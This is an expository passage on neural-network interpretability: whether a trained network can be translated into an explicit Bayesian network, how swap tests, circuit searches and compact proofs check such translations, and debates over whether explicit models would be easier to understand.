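Both theorems are about the information in a policy, regardless of the mechanism that produces it. If someone replaced the mat program with a printed list of values of q and the best action for each, the experimenter would recover the same Bayesian network. Yet the list has no variable for rain and does no inference. Levine therefore stresses that the causal theorem does not establish how, or even whether, the agent represents the model. Under the three standards for a translation, the recovered network can match the agent's behaviour without matching its computation.

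The recovered numbers describe the real environment only because the agent is competent in it. If the program has not adjusted to the new drains, its switch will still give 0.90 for rain alone instead of 0.70, which reflects the program's model rather than the actual pavement. Richens and colleagues also allow for this reading. If an agent acts almost optimally according to its own model, the algorithm returns that model, whether or not it is correct. Anyone using the algorithm this way has to assume that the agent has a model and acts on it consistently.

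An algorithm that recovers the model from behaviour works on any agent that meets the conditions, and needs neither access to its activations nor labelled examples. But it can miss knowledge that a researcher might find in the activations. For example, an agent that knows the environment but plans badly would appear ignorant.

### Asking a language model for facts

A language model has no known utility, but it can answer questions in words. The simplest approach is to ask it for facts and write them down. GPTKB, a project that Yujia Hu, Simon Razniewski and colleagues released in 2024, did this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. A program asked the model for all the facts it could give about one subject, as triples such as (Space Needle, located in, Seattle). It then asked about each new person, place or thing in the answers, and so on. The result had about 100 million triples on 2.9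 million subjects.

After collecting the triples, the builders had to merge duplicates, because different answers may use "located in" and "city" for the same relation, or two names for one person. Some triples are also false, and a false one can lead the program to generate questions about something that doesn't exist. However, a person can check each triple separately.

A list of triples is an explicit but limited model. It has no probabilities, so it cannot represent how strongly wet pavement suggests rain. It also doesn't represent what follows from a change, so if someone edits the city of the Space Needle, no other triple changes.

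### Asking for a graph and its tables

To get a Bayesian network from a neural network's answers, a person has to ask it for arrows and probabilities. The obvious way to get the arrows is to go through the variables in pairs and ask whether one affects the other. Thirty variables make 435 pairs. Richens and Everitt note that language models had already reached state-of-the-art accuracy on tests of causal reasoning, though researchers disagree about how the models do it and whether it counts as causal reasoning. A model can answer correctly about smoking and cancer because many texts state the answer. Such answers are enough to build a graph, but they give little assurance that the model will be right about variables nobody has written about.

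Even correct answers can produce the wrong graph. Pearl's pavement network has five variables and five arrows. If a person asks a model, for each pair, whether one variable affects the other, the correct answer is yes for nine pairs, and drawing an arrow for each would give nine arrows instead of five. The season, for example, affects how slippery the pavement is, but only through rain, the sprinkler and wetness. To recover the five arrows, the person has to ask whether one variable affects another when all the others are held fixed, which is much harder to answer from ordinary text.

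In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization*, Nafar and colleagues (2025) asked language models for the conditional probabilities in the tables of 80 published Bayesian networks, from fields including healthcare and finance. The answers were closer to the published tables than random tables, uniform tables, or estimates from the probabilities the models assigned to the next token. Improving on a uniform table takes little knowledge, such as that rain makes a wet pavement more likely than not. Some of the published networks may also have been in the models' training data, since they are on the internet.

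Nafar and colleagues suggest using the elicited numbers as a starting point and correcting them with data. A common way to do this is to treat an elicited probability as if it came from a number of imaginary observations. Suppose a language model estimates that rain alone wets the pavement with probability 0.85, and a person treats this as ten imaginary days, 8.5 of them wet. If the pavement was wet on four of six real days with rain alone, the combined estimate is 12.5 / 16 = 0.78, compared with 0.67 from the real days alone. The language model's estimate matters less as real days accumulate. This is useful for building a Bayesian network of the pavement, but as the data correct the tables, the tables become a poorer description of what the language model had stored.

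### Why the answers may not form one model

Suppose a language model gives these replies in four separate conversations:

- The probability of rain is 0.2.
- With rain, the pavement is wet with probability 0.93.
- Without rain, the pavement is wet with probability 0.28.
- Given a wet pavement, the probability of rain is 0.7.

Each probability is plausible on its own, but the first three imply that the probability of rain given a wet pavement is 0.186 / (0.186 + 0.224) = 0.45, which contradicts the fourth. No joint distribution fits all four, so no Bayesian network could return them.

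Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, tested whether language models' probability judgments obey identities that hold for any coherent set of probabilities. For example, P(A) + P(B) must equal P(A and B) + P(A or B) for any two events A and B. The judgments often broke these identities, in systematic ways that resembled human errors. Better models may make smaller errors, but researchers would need to test each model to find out.

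Someone who asks only for table entries will never notice the problem, because any six probabilities between 0 and 1 define a coherent Bayesian network for the pavement, however inconsistent the source. With the first three replies above, the network would return 0.45 for a question that the language model answers with 0.7, so it would be a poor translation of the language model. Starting from the 0.7 and working backwards to the table entries would give a different network, and the replies don't determine which network is the better translation.

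Answers can also change with the form of the question. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar and colleagues (2023) varied only the formatting of prompts, such as separators and spacing, without changing their meaning. The accuracy of one LLaMA-2 model differed by up to 76 percentage points between formats. That model was small by current standards, and the test measured task accuracy, not stated probabilities. Still, anyone who elicits a table should ask for each entry in several wordings and report the spread. If the replies for one entry range from 0.6 to 0.9, recording only 0.75 hides the fact that the language model has no single value to copy.

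Omissions are harder to detect, because nobody has a complete list of the knowledge stored in a language model. If a person asks only about rain and the pavement, the resulting Bayesian network has two variables and may be accurate about both. But if the pavement is wet and somebody reports that the sprinkler is on, the network can't lower the probability of rain in response, although the language model might do so in conversation. Asking more questions helps only with the variables that a person thinks to ask about, and some of the language model's concepts may have no name.

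## How to test whether a translation is correct

An explicit model can look plausible and still misdescribe the network it came from. Measuring fidelity, or how well an explicit model's answers match the network's, cannot distinguish two models that always give the same answers but reach them differently. To tell them apart, researchers change something inside the network and check whether each explicit model predicts the result. Such tests rule out many wrong descriptions, but several descriptions often pass, and almost any description can pass a badly designed test.

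### Swapping activations between inputs

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out the theory behind this kind of test. It points out that anyone with a network's weights can already list every low-level cause of its output, but that people lack a simpler account that stays faithful to those causes. An explicit model is a causal abstraction of a network if its variables can be matched with parts of the network so that changing a variable has the same effect as changing the matching part.

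The usual way to make the change is an interchange intervention:

1. Run the network on one input and record the value of the chosen part.
2. Run the network on another input, called the base, but overwrite that part with the recorded value and let the rest of the network continue as usual.
3. Do the same with the matching variable in the explicit model, and compare the two answers.

The share of swaps on which the answers agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

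The two-input network for rain is small enough to test completely. With W for a wet pavement, S for the sprinkler and h = max(0, W + S − 1), it computes

log-odds of rain = −3.638 + 5.142 W − 0.744 S − 1.933 h

Suppose the network decides "rain" when the log-odds are above zero. One explicit model of this decision has a variable V, which is true if the pavement is wet and the sprinkler is on, and it decides "rain" if the pavement is wet and V is false. In a rival model, V is true whenever the sprinkler is on, and the rule for the decision is the same. Both models match the network on all four inputs, so both have perfect fidelity. To test them, a researcher matches V with h and swaps:

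| Base input | Input that supplies h | h | Network's decision | First model | Rival model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wet, off | wet, on | 1 | no rain | no rain | no rain |
| wet, on | wet, off | 0 | rain | rain | rain |
| wet, off | dry, on | 0 | rain | rain | no rain |
| wet, on | dry, on | 0 | rain | rain | no rain |

Both models correctly predict that the decision reverses in the first row, where the log-odds fall from 1.504 to −0.429. Their predictions differ in the third row. On a dry day with the sprinkler on, h is 0, so copying it into the base changes nothing, but the rival model copies "sprinkler on" and wrongly predicts a change. Over all 16 pairs of inputs, the first model is 100% accurate and the rival is 87.5% accurate.

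The test is much stricter than a comparison of outputs. Each explicit model of this form combines one of 16 possible rules for computing V from the two inputs with one of 256 rules for deciding from W, S and V, which gives 4,096 models. Of these, 256 match the network's decisions on every input, but only two of those also pass every swap. The two differ only in which value of V is labeled "true".

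Some swaps put the network into a state that no input could produce. In the first row, h indicates a wet pavement with the sprinkler on, while S indicates that the sprinkler is off. The Bayesian network of the pavement has no answer for this case, because the sprinkler can't be both on and off. The theory of Geiger and colleagues also leaves out probability, so the test can represent a Bayesian network only as a particular inference algorithm.

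Real networks seldom pass every swap. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes the practical aim for large networks as approximate causal abstraction, which has looser criteria for a match. If features are directions rather than single units, a researcher also has to re-express the activations in new coordinates using a function called an alignment map, swap some of the coordinates and convert the result back. Distributed alignment search trains the map by gradient descent until the swaps produce the answers that the explicit model predicts.

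### Several explanations can pass

The two towns from the earlier example, where rain has probability 0.2 and 0.1, give the network for rain the same weights. An explicit model for either town could start from the log-odds of rain before any observation, add the strength of the evidence and return the total. For a wet pavement with the sprinkler off:

| | Starting log-odds | Evidence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
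| First town | −1.386 | 2.890 | 1.504 |
| Second town | −2.197 | 3.701 | 1.504 |

A researcher can match "evidence" with the network's total plus 1.386 or with the total plus 2.197. Both matches pass every swap, since they differ only by a constant. But the two explicit models differ on how often it rains and on whether wet pavement multiplies the odds of rain by 18 or by about 40, and only the town's rain records could show which is right.

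Explanations can also differ in their steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Méloux and colleagues, who went through the possible explanations of small networks and found that many algorithms can be aligned with the same network. A researcher who stops at the first explanation that passes would miss the others. The count of 256 models for rain fell to two because the researcher had fixed in advance which part of the network had to match V. If V may match any part or combination of parts, more explanations can pass.

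### When the mapping can be anything

Sutter and colleagues took this freedom to its limit. They proved that if the alignment map may be as complicated as one likes, any algorithm that solves a task can be matched perfectly with any neural network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed, even if the list is infinite, as with all finite texts.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
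- In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
- The network has enough units, computed in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues argue that the second assumption almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights, if one ignores rounding. They accept that the second and third assumptions can fail in some settings.

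The second assumption means that the activations identify the input, so a complicated enough map can convert them into whatever variables the algorithm uses. The third assumption guarantees that some activations lead to the answer the algorithm gives after a swap, and the map can produce those activations.

Even the rival model for rain can be made to pass this way. The output unit receives three values, W, S and h. Suppose the map matches V with S and replaces h with h − W × S, which is 0 on every real input. After the researcher swaps S, the map converts back by adding W × S to the third value, using the new S. This gives the h that belongs to the new state of the sprinkler. The rival model now passes all 16 swaps because the map itself computes W × S, repeating the hidden unit's calculation.

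Sutter and colleagues then checked whether gradient descent can find such maps. In one task, a small feedforward network received four lists of numbers and had to output whether the first two and the last two were either both equal pairs or both unequal pairs. They compared the network with an algorithm that tests each pair for equality and then checks whether the two results agree. With linear maps, which only rotate or reflect the activations, the match was much worse in the third layer than in the earlier ones. Researchers might have concluded that this showed where the network stores the equalities. With non-linear maps, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and it exceeded 80% even in an untrained network with random weights.

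Their other main experiment used Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights. Each text mentions two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gives something to. The model has to continue with "Juana". The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA. Only the two larger models learned the task. But with non-linear maps, the algorithm matched untrained models of every size with 100% accuracy. Untrained models can't do the task, which violates the theorem's fifth assumption, so this result goes beyond what the theorem covers. The algorithm can't have been in their random weights, so training the map must have supplied it.

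Coppola's implicit factor graphs have the same problem, because they also exist for random weights. A score of 100% is weak evidence that the translation is correct until someone has tried the same map on a network known not to contain the algorithm.

The most common safeguard is to restrict the map, for example to linear maps. These did better in the Pythia model with 410 million weights, where their accuracy rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while the most complicated map scored nearly 100% throughout. But using only linear maps assumes that the network stores the relevant variables as directions, which is part of what researchers want to find out. Sutter and colleagues add that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy, so the maps may also learn some of the task themselves. They recommend linear maps where there is reason to expect directions,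 but otherwise see no principled way to decide how much complexity to accept for a better match.

A more convincing check is whether the map also works on new kinds of input. Sutter and colleagues found that the maps had low accuracy on sentences containing names that had not appeared in training. The maps had worked on new sentences with familiar names, so an ordinary held-out test set would have missed the problem. Gao and colleagues passed a harder test when they correctly predicted that their model would misjudge long nested lists, because a map that had only learned the task would not be expected to predict the network's mistakes.

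### Searching for the right subnetwork

Some researchers work in the other order. They first look for a subnetwork, or circuit, that accounts for a behaviour, and then interpret its parts. They have to choose among subnetworks, and there may be a great many.

Suppose somebody splits the hidden unit for rain into 20 identical units, each with an outgoing weight of −0.0967. The network still computes the same function, apart from rounding. When the pavement is wet and the sprinkler is on, the rest of the network contributes log-odds of 0.760, so eight of the copies are enough to bring the total below zero and produce the decision "no rain". Any eight will do, so there are 125,970 equally small subnetworks that produce this decision, and no copy belongs to all of them.

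The search is easy here because the copies are alike. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how hard it is in general for plain feedforward networks. Even for a single input, it is NP-complete to decide whether a network contains a circuit, a subnetwork with at most a given number of units, that produces the same output as the whole network. The problem remains hard for shallow networks. The smallest such circuit is also hard to approximate, under all five notions of approximation they considered.

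If the subnetwork has to match the whole network on every possible input, the problem moves to a class believed to be harder still, partly because checking even one candidate means ruling out disagreement on every input. Adolfi and colleagues think this gap in difficulty helps to explain why a subnetwork can look right on a test set and then fail elsewhere. Programs that solve many large NP-complete problems in practice could be applied to the version with one input, but there is no comparable shortcut for the version with all inputs.

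These results are about worst cases. Trained networks could have some structure that makes the search easier, although Adolfi and colleagues think the evidence so far is against this. The results also apply to the search for single units in transformers, because transformers contain feedforward networks.

Adolfi and colleagues define a less demanding target, the quasi-minimal subnetwork circuit, which reproduces the behaviour and contains at least one known breaking point, a unit whose removal changes the output. For one input, a program can find such a subnetwork quickly by removing units one after another until the output changes, then putting the last one back. The remaining units may include many that do nothing useful, because the program stopped before testing them.

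A well-known automated method tests a network's components one at a time and removes those that hardly affect its behaviour. Adolfi and colleagues argue that such methods are well equipped to find quasi-minimal subnetworks but unlikely to find minimal ones. This would explain why the methods have produced some useful results but also leave in superfluous parts and vary widely between tasks. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability: Automated Circuit Discovery with Provable Guarantees* (2026) continues the work on more rigorous versions.

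Whether a quasi-minimal subnetwork is good enough depends on its use. Adolfi and colleagues take the pragmatic view that an explanation should be short and should let people predict or control something. In the network with 20 copies, a person who has isolated eight of them can break that subnetwork by removing any one. Removing the same unit from the whole network doesn't change the decision, because 19 copies remain. The person would have to remove 13 to change it. An explanation that is useful for controlling the subnetwork can therefore be useless for controlling the whole network.

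### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

A swap test covers only the swaps that somebody performs. To cover every input, *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a network to prove a lower bound on its accuracy. A good explanation should allow a short proof, because the prover can skip most of the cases, and a high bound, because the explanation leaves little out.

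Researchers trained 151 transformers, each with a different random seed, to return the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer with a single attention head and no feedforward network. Their average accuracy was 99.92%.

From the last position, the attention head weights all four numbers, giving larger ones much more weight, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of 1. The order of the numbers hardly matters. The head then copies what it attends to into the output. For the numbers 50, 49, 49 and 49, the 50 gets about 53% of the attention, slightly more than the three 49s together.

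Anyone can prove the exact accuracy of such a model without an explanation, by running it on all 64⁴ (about 16.8 million) inputs. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 proof strategies, nearly all of which use some of the explanation to avoid this. They measured the length of a proof by the number of arithmetic operations needed to carry it out:

| Proof | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy, averaged over the models |
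|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 2⁴⁷, about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵, about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern in the attention scores | 2²¹, about 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up errors | 2²¹, about 2 million | 34.9% |

The proof in the second row relies on attention taking an average. Consider the input 12, 40, 7, 25. If the model gives the right answer when the only numbers smaller than 40, apart from the final 25, are 12s, and also when they are all 7s, then it gives the right answer when they are a mixture of 12s and 7s. Checking a few simple inputs can therefore show that the model is right on a much larger number of complicated ones.

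The shorter proofs go further and replace parts of the network with the explanation's description of them. The proof then has to assume the most harmful possible value for anything the description leaves out. The models get 99.92% of inputs right, so the drop to 70.2% in guaranteed accuracy comes from these omissions, not from a fault in the models.

The guarantee therefore measures how faithful the description is. According to the explanation, one simple pattern accounts for nearly all of the attention scores. Among proofs of the same type and length, the guarantee tended to be higher for models that came closer to this pattern. The relationship was fairly loose. For the type of proof with the clearest trend, closeness to the pattern accounted for 41% of the variation in the guarantee. Shorter proofs also tended to leave fewer numbers unexplained, meaning numbers that somebody would have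 to measure to complete the description.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025), which proposes a framework of explanatory virtues for this field, discusses compact proofs as a way to score an explanation for accuracy and simplicity together. This is an attractive answer to the problem of arbitrary mappings, because a mapping that performs the whole task itself would have to appear in the proof, and its length would lower the score. But a proof about accuracy doesn't show that an explanation is the only one. It also requires a precise definition of a right answer, which exists for a task like "return the largest number" but not for "give sensible advice about sprinklers".

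The main obstacle is error that accumulates without any known pattern. The attention scores come from a product of several weight matrices, and treating that product as one simple pattern leaves only a small error. Gross and colleagues tried to save computation by simplifying each matrix separately, but they then had to assume that the small errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed nothing useful.

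Addition shows the same effect on a smaller scale. A hundred independent errors of 0.01, each up or down at random, typically shift a total by about 0.1, but a proof that doesn't use their signs has to allow for a shift of 1. In a network, errors also pass through further layers, which can enlarge them. In practice such errors don't build up, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation why. If so, a description could be right about everything a person would care about and still not support a useful proof.

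They suggest that future work might replace worst-case proofs with heuristic arguments about what typically happens. That would give up certainty, the reason for using proofs, but might make it possible to study larger networks. Their own models had no feedforward layers and only one attention head, and even there they could not shorten the part of the proof that deals with copying.

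## Whether a large explicit model would be easier to understand

Even if somebody translated a language model exactly into a Bayesian network and proved the translation correct, a person would still have to read the network. The pavement network is easy to read because it has only three nodes and everybody knows what rain is. A Bayesian network that stored as much as a language model would be vastly larger, and a learning program would have created most of its nodes without naming them. People disagree about how much easier it would be to understand than the original weights.

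### What the labels contribute

In 2022, the AI alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that much of the apparent readability of Bayesian networks comes from their labels. In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, he points out that the mathematics of Pearl's network of the season, the rain, the sprinkler and the slippery pavement never uses these words. Replacing every name with a random string would leave every calculation unchanged. The same graph could describe how the season affects room temperature and exercise, how both affect a person's sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.

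Without its labels, the small pavement network looks like this:

- k7 is true with probability 0.2.
- q2 is true with probability 0.3, whatever the value of k7.
- z9 is true with probability 0.99 if both k7 and q2 are true, 0.90 if only k7 is, 0.80 if only q2 is, and 0.05 if neither is.

A reader can still see that k7 and q2 are independent and that each makes z9 more likely, and can work out that, once z9 is known to be true, learning that q2 is true makes k7 less likely. But nothing in the list shows that it concerns the weather. To find that out, the reader would have to compare the nodes with things in the world, much as researchers do when they look for what activates a unit in a neural network. Wentworth considers this matching the whole point of interpretability, and thinks we are no better at it for Bayesian networks than for neural networks. He sees an advantage in unnamed units,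 because a node called "sprinkler" can make people think they know what it represents when nobody has checked.

Some people replied that a node's label can be meaningful because of where the node gets its value. A node is about rain if its value comes from a rain gauge or from a column of weather records headed "rain". A designer who builds a network by hand also decides how each node relates to observations. Wentworth answered that nobody could build by hand a model that does what deep learning does, so a fair comparison must be with an explicit model that learned its structure. He added that even in programs written by people, variables often stop matching their names, and that many ordinary bugs are of this kind.

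The reply about rain gauges works for nodes that somebody observes, but neural networks have those too. For example, we know which input to a language model stands for the word "rain". Hidden nodes are harder to interpret because the data contain no measurements of them. Hand-built Bayesian networks usually have few hidden nodes, and their designers can say what they meant by each one. In a neural network, almost every unit is hidden. A large Bayesian network that learned its own hidden variables would have the same problem.

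### Size and structure

A later commenter on Wentworth's post accepts the argument about labels but calls the title too strong. A probabilistic model with 5 unlabelled parameters is clearly easier to understand than a neural network that needs 5,000 for the same problem, but if the numbers are a trillion and a quadrillion, nobody can understand either one. They expect a probabilistic model with general, human-level abilities to need billions of unlabelled nodes and connections inferred from data. Just looking at a billion nodes for one second each, without a break, would take about 32 years.

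Another commenter doubted that an explicit model would need many fewer parameters. Flexible probabilistic models generally need about as many as neural networks. They can use far fewer when people understand a process well enough to constrain the model tightly, as in physics experiments, or when the data are too noisy to support a more complicated model.

Other replies concerned the structure of an explicit model. If researchers found that a neural network was running a known inference algorithm on a large Bayesian network, they would regard this as great progress, even if they could not interpret a single node. Anyone who uses a Bayesian network directly has this knowledge from the start. Wentworth partly accepted this point.

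The knowledge is useful even without labels. A reader of the k7 network knows that its answers cannot contradict one another, and that changing the table for z9 will not change the probability of q2 as long as nobody has observed z9. The reader can't assume either of these things about a language model's replies.

Explicit structure helps people trace a calculation, but it doesn't restrict what a large network can calculate. A table of zeros and ones can act as "and", "or" or "not", so a big enough Bayesian network of small tables can carry out any fixed logical calculation. This casts doubt on a stronger version of this reply, which holds that structure also limits what a system can do, and that there should be fewer places to hide an unwanted computation because an inference algorithm only combines local tables.

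People understand some very large explicit systems, so size alone need not prevent understanding. One participant in the discussion mentioned game engines, epidemic simulators and software for rendering animated films. Perhaps no single engineer understands all the code in such a system, but the engineers divided the work into parts, gave each part a purpose and chose the names. These examples are weaker evidence about learned models, because no one chooses the parts of a learned model.

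### Whether the subject or the training is to blame

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early advocate of AI safety research, and others have complained that modern AI systems are giant inscrutable matrices, and some conclude that developers should look for a more readable kind. The pseudonymous writer 1a3orn disputed this in *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), arguing that the difficulty comes mainly from the subject matter. People can write about anything that exists, once existed or could never exist. A model that predicts all of this text as well as GPT-4 has to represent an understanding of the entire world, and 1a3orn confidently predicts that any such model would be hard to interpret at first, whatever its form.

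1a3orn also compares neural networks with brains, the other known example of general intelligence. Neurons fire at different times, and measuring the strength of a single connection between them can take a lot of work. An artificial network runs in fixed steps on digital hardware, and researchers can copy every weight exactly. By this comparison, weight matrices are the easiest to read of the options known to work.

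Nobody has built a Bayesian network or a set of rules that predicts text as well as a large language model, so nobody has tested whether one would be easier to understand. But a model's training method, as well as its subject, affects how hard it is to understand. Kumar and colleagues' two networks produced the same image of a skull, and Gao and colleagues' sparse and ordinary transformers predicted the same kind of code, yet one of each pair was much easier to interpret.

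In *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), Cole Wyeth argues that even a short and elegant learning algorithm would end up complicated. He cites Shane Legg's theorem that a predictor able to learn every sequence up to a certain complexity, measured by the length of the shortest program that generates the sequence, must itself be about that complex. He notes that the algorithm for training a transformer is already fairly simple, but the trained model is not. He expects a very capable learner to end up looking like noise, because a perfectly compressed file has no patterns left. He calls the essay intuitive speculation.

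Legg's theorem rules out a short model of everything, but it does not settle whether a long one could be readable in parts. An encyclopedia has high complexity in the theorem's sense, since no short program could generate it, but a person can read one article without the others. Perfect compression would spoil this by removing the repeated headings and cross-references that help readers find their way.

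In August 2025, contributors to an online forum debated whether opaque AI had been inevitable. One opened the debate by asking how a system would come to represent the fact that tyres are usually black. If programmers wrote such facts into the source code, it would become impossibly long, because it would also have to cover tyres of other colours and muddy tyres that don't look black. If the system learned them, its learning algorithm could be short and clear, but GPT-3's learning algorithm was short and clear too. The same contributor asked whether anyone would feel better about an unlabelled causal graph with 175 billion arrows, one for each of GPT-3's weights.

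Some participants thought opacity was avoidable, and one drew an analogy with computer security. Programmers can often prove that a program is secure if they restrict themselves to methods that make proofs easy, but proving much about an unknown program file from the internet is very hard. The participant argued that developers should likewise restrict how a model is made instead of studying it afterwards. Another participant suggested that people might once have hoped for a learning algorithm that stored every concept in a known format, with a known role in the system's reasoning. A person could then look up any one of a billion concepts without understanding the rest.

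Others would accept an unreadable model of the world if the system's goals were readable and kept separate from it. The objection was that the goals would have to refer to concepts in the learned model, so somebody would still have to find those concepts and check that they matched ours. One participant argued against explicit models on the grounds that systems of rules and definitions had done worse than numerical methods on nearly every benchmark of intelligence since the 1990s. This record shows that explicit systems are hard to make capable, but it doesn't show that every capable learner must be as hard to understand as today's.

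None of the participants could name a working system that combined a language model's breadth with a known format for its concepts. The Neural Bayesian Networks of Briglia and colleagues are a small step towards one, because training does not change their graph, but a person has to draw the graph first.

### The claim that the mechanism is already known

In *Understanding Artificial Neural Networks*, Guest, Nuñez Hernández and Blokpoel (2026) reject the premise that neural networks are black boxes. They argue that because people designed and built these networks, they know their structure, their purpose and the mathematical function they are trained to approximate. They consider it inappropriate at best and malicious at worst to claim that nobody knows how neural networks work, and think such claims help to sell AI by making it seem mysterious. They add that every computational system, from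 a pendulum to a database, can behave in ways people don't predict, but experts still understand such systems.

The dispute predates their preprint. In January 2023, Matt Welsh wrote in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that nobody understands how large AI models work. Another contributor thanked him for making a claim that could be contradicted.

Much of the disagreement is about what "understand" means. The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished between the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses and the physical details of how it runs. For a neural network, people know the task and the physical details but usually not the algorithm. For example, researchers had every weight of the small transformer that did modular addition but still had to discover its algorithm. Knowing the algorithm also has practical value, as Gao and colleagues needed it to predict their model's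 mistakes on nested lists.

Guest and colleagues are right that not knowing an algorithm is no reason to treat a network as mysterious. But knowing the mechanism in their sense doesn't help anyone choose between a Bayesian network and a neural network. A Bayesian network with a billion unlabelled nodes would also have a known mechanism, since anyone could inspect its tables and inference algorithm, but they still couldn't tell what a particular node represents.

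### How learned graphs compare with expert knowledge

Existing Bayesian networks are smaller than the models imagined so far, but they provide evidence because programs can learn their graphs from data. In *How do some Bayesian Network machine learned graphs compare to causal knowledge?*, Constantinou, Fenton and Neil (2018) took four published networks whose graphs came from domain knowledge and ran up to 14 learning algorithms on data for the same variables. Two of the networks, built with help from psychologists and psychiatrists, concern violence by patients discharged from secure hospitals and by released prisoners. A third predicts the results of football teams. The last describes the London rental market, and the researchers generated its data from the network itself, so in that case they knew the true graph.

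The table gives the range across the algorithms. An arrow counts as missing if the algorithm drew no connection between the two variables in either direction.

| Subject | Variables | Records | Expert arrows | Learned correctly | Missing | Extra arrows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharged patients | 52 | 386 | 83 | 2–10 | 65–79 | 19–30 |
| Released prisoners | 56 | 953 | 102 | 1–13 | 84–93 | 33–61 |
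| Football teams | 17 | 300 | 22 | 0–5 | 16–17 | 6–9 |
| Rental market (simulated) | 27 | 1,000 | 31 | 4–18 | 8–14 | 4–7 |

On the real data, even the best algorithm missed nearly three-quarters of the experts' arrows. The algorithms also disagreed among themselves about the rest.

The experts' graphs mostly predicted the main outcomes better than the learned ones, though the experts may have been wrong about some arrows, since nobody knows the true graph of violence among released prisoners. The experts' network had a 0.886 chance of assigning a higher risk to a randomly chosen prisoner who reoffended violently than to one who didn't, compared with 0.746 for the best learned network and 0.5 for guessing. For a football team's points in the next season, the experts' network chose the right range 55% of the time, compared with 21% to 31% for the learned networks. The learned graphs did better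 on some secondary outcomes, including substance misuse among the prisoners.

The learned graphs scored far better than the experts' graphs on all the real data, using a standard score that rewards fit to the data and penalises extra parameters. In the simulation, however, some incorrect graphs scored higher than the true graph that had generated the data when the sample had 1,000 records. The true graph scored highest with larger samples. Constantinou and colleagues conclude that the score becomes unreliable when data are limited, which is common in practice. They ran every algorithm with its default settings, so careful tuning might have produced better graphs.

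All the variables in the learned graphs had clear names, which came with the data, but clear names don't make the arrows trustworthy. In the paper's example, smoking causes both yellow teeth and lung cancer. An arrow from yellow teeth to lung cancer would be a mistake, and a person who believed it might expect tooth whitening to prevent cancer. The experts had also included some variables that nobody had measured, which the researchers removed before the comparison. A program that inferred such hidden variables from the data would have no column headings to use as names.

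### Following a Bayesian network's reasoning

People may find a Bayesian network's conclusions hard to follow even if its arrows are correct and its variables have familiar names. In *Bayesian vs Neural Networks*, a blog post written during the Covid pandemic, the computer scientist Ehud Reiter describes Bayesian models as transparent but not intuitive, because one can state exactly what the network does, but most people struggle with probabilities and complex explanations. He bases this on his experience in a research group that studies how to explain Bayesian networks and doesn't report an experiment, so the post doesn't show how often readers misunderstand them.

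The group was working on several remedies. Jaime Sevilla was developing approximations of Bayesian reasoning that are easier to explain, Miruna Clinciu had collected explanations written by people, and Sameen Maruf was running experiments on adapting explanations to what users expect.

An approximation can lose interactions between variables, as the pavement example shows. If the pavement is wet and the sprinkler is on, a simple explanation might consider the two observations separately and ignore the sprinkler, which by itself is independent of rain. That would leave out explaining away and give a probability of rain of 0.457 instead of 0.236. A reader can follow one such interaction, but a network with fifty variables could have a great many.

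Reiter still sees good reasons to use Bayesian networks in medicine. Developers can justify each part to doctors and regulators, and can take one part from a clinical trial, another from data and another from expert judgement. If there are new figures on how well a vaccine works against a new variant in one age group, developers can update that part without changing the rest. None of this requires anyone to follow the whole calculation. But he thinks it would be stupid to use a Bayesian network to identify pictures of cats, a task where training data are plentiful and nobody needs a justification.

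### Objections from Cyc's developers

Parisi and Hart (2020), in *Bayesian Networks Are Not the Solution to Opening Machine Learning’s Black Box*, make the opposite criticism, that Bayesian networks are not explicit enough. They wrote for the company behind Cyc, a reasoning system with a hand-built store of 25 million principles and rules of thumb, and they recommend Cyc as the solution.

Parisi and Hart mainly object that a Bayesian network has only one kind of arrow. Someone with a male sibling has a brother by definition, but a network would represent this with a probability of 1 and the same kind of arrow it uses for rain causing wet pavements. The network gives the right answers but doesn't show why the link holds. They also mention that a woman in hospital is more likely than other women to have a newborn baby, although neither causes the other. This example is less convincing, because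 a designer can add a node for giving birth, with an arrow to each of the other two.

They also object to the size of the tables. A yes-or-no node with five yes-or-no parents needs a table with 2⁵ = 32 rows. Their larger example has variables with 100, 200 and 300 possible values, and they call the resulting table astronomical. A table over all three has 100 × 200 × 300 = 6 million entries, which a computer can handle easily but no person would read.

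Their most relevant objection is that if a statistical program learns the graph or the probabilities, these may be as much of a black box as a neural network. This is consistent with Wentworth's view that the explicit form provides little understanding by itself, and with the gap that Constantinou and colleagues found between learned and expert graphs.

Cyc outputs its reasons as sentences. For example, its answer to whether tired lifeguards have trouble doing their job is yes, because lifeguards have to perform athletic activities and tired people have trouble with those. Each reason has further reasons behind it, such as that lifeguards must be able to swim. This example is easy to follow, but Parisi and Hart also report that a typical query in a Cyc application takes a couple of thousand inference steps. Reading them all at five seconds each would take nearly three hours. Most users would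 prefer a summary, but it could leave out the step where the reasoning went wrong.

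## Translating between a machine's concepts and a person's

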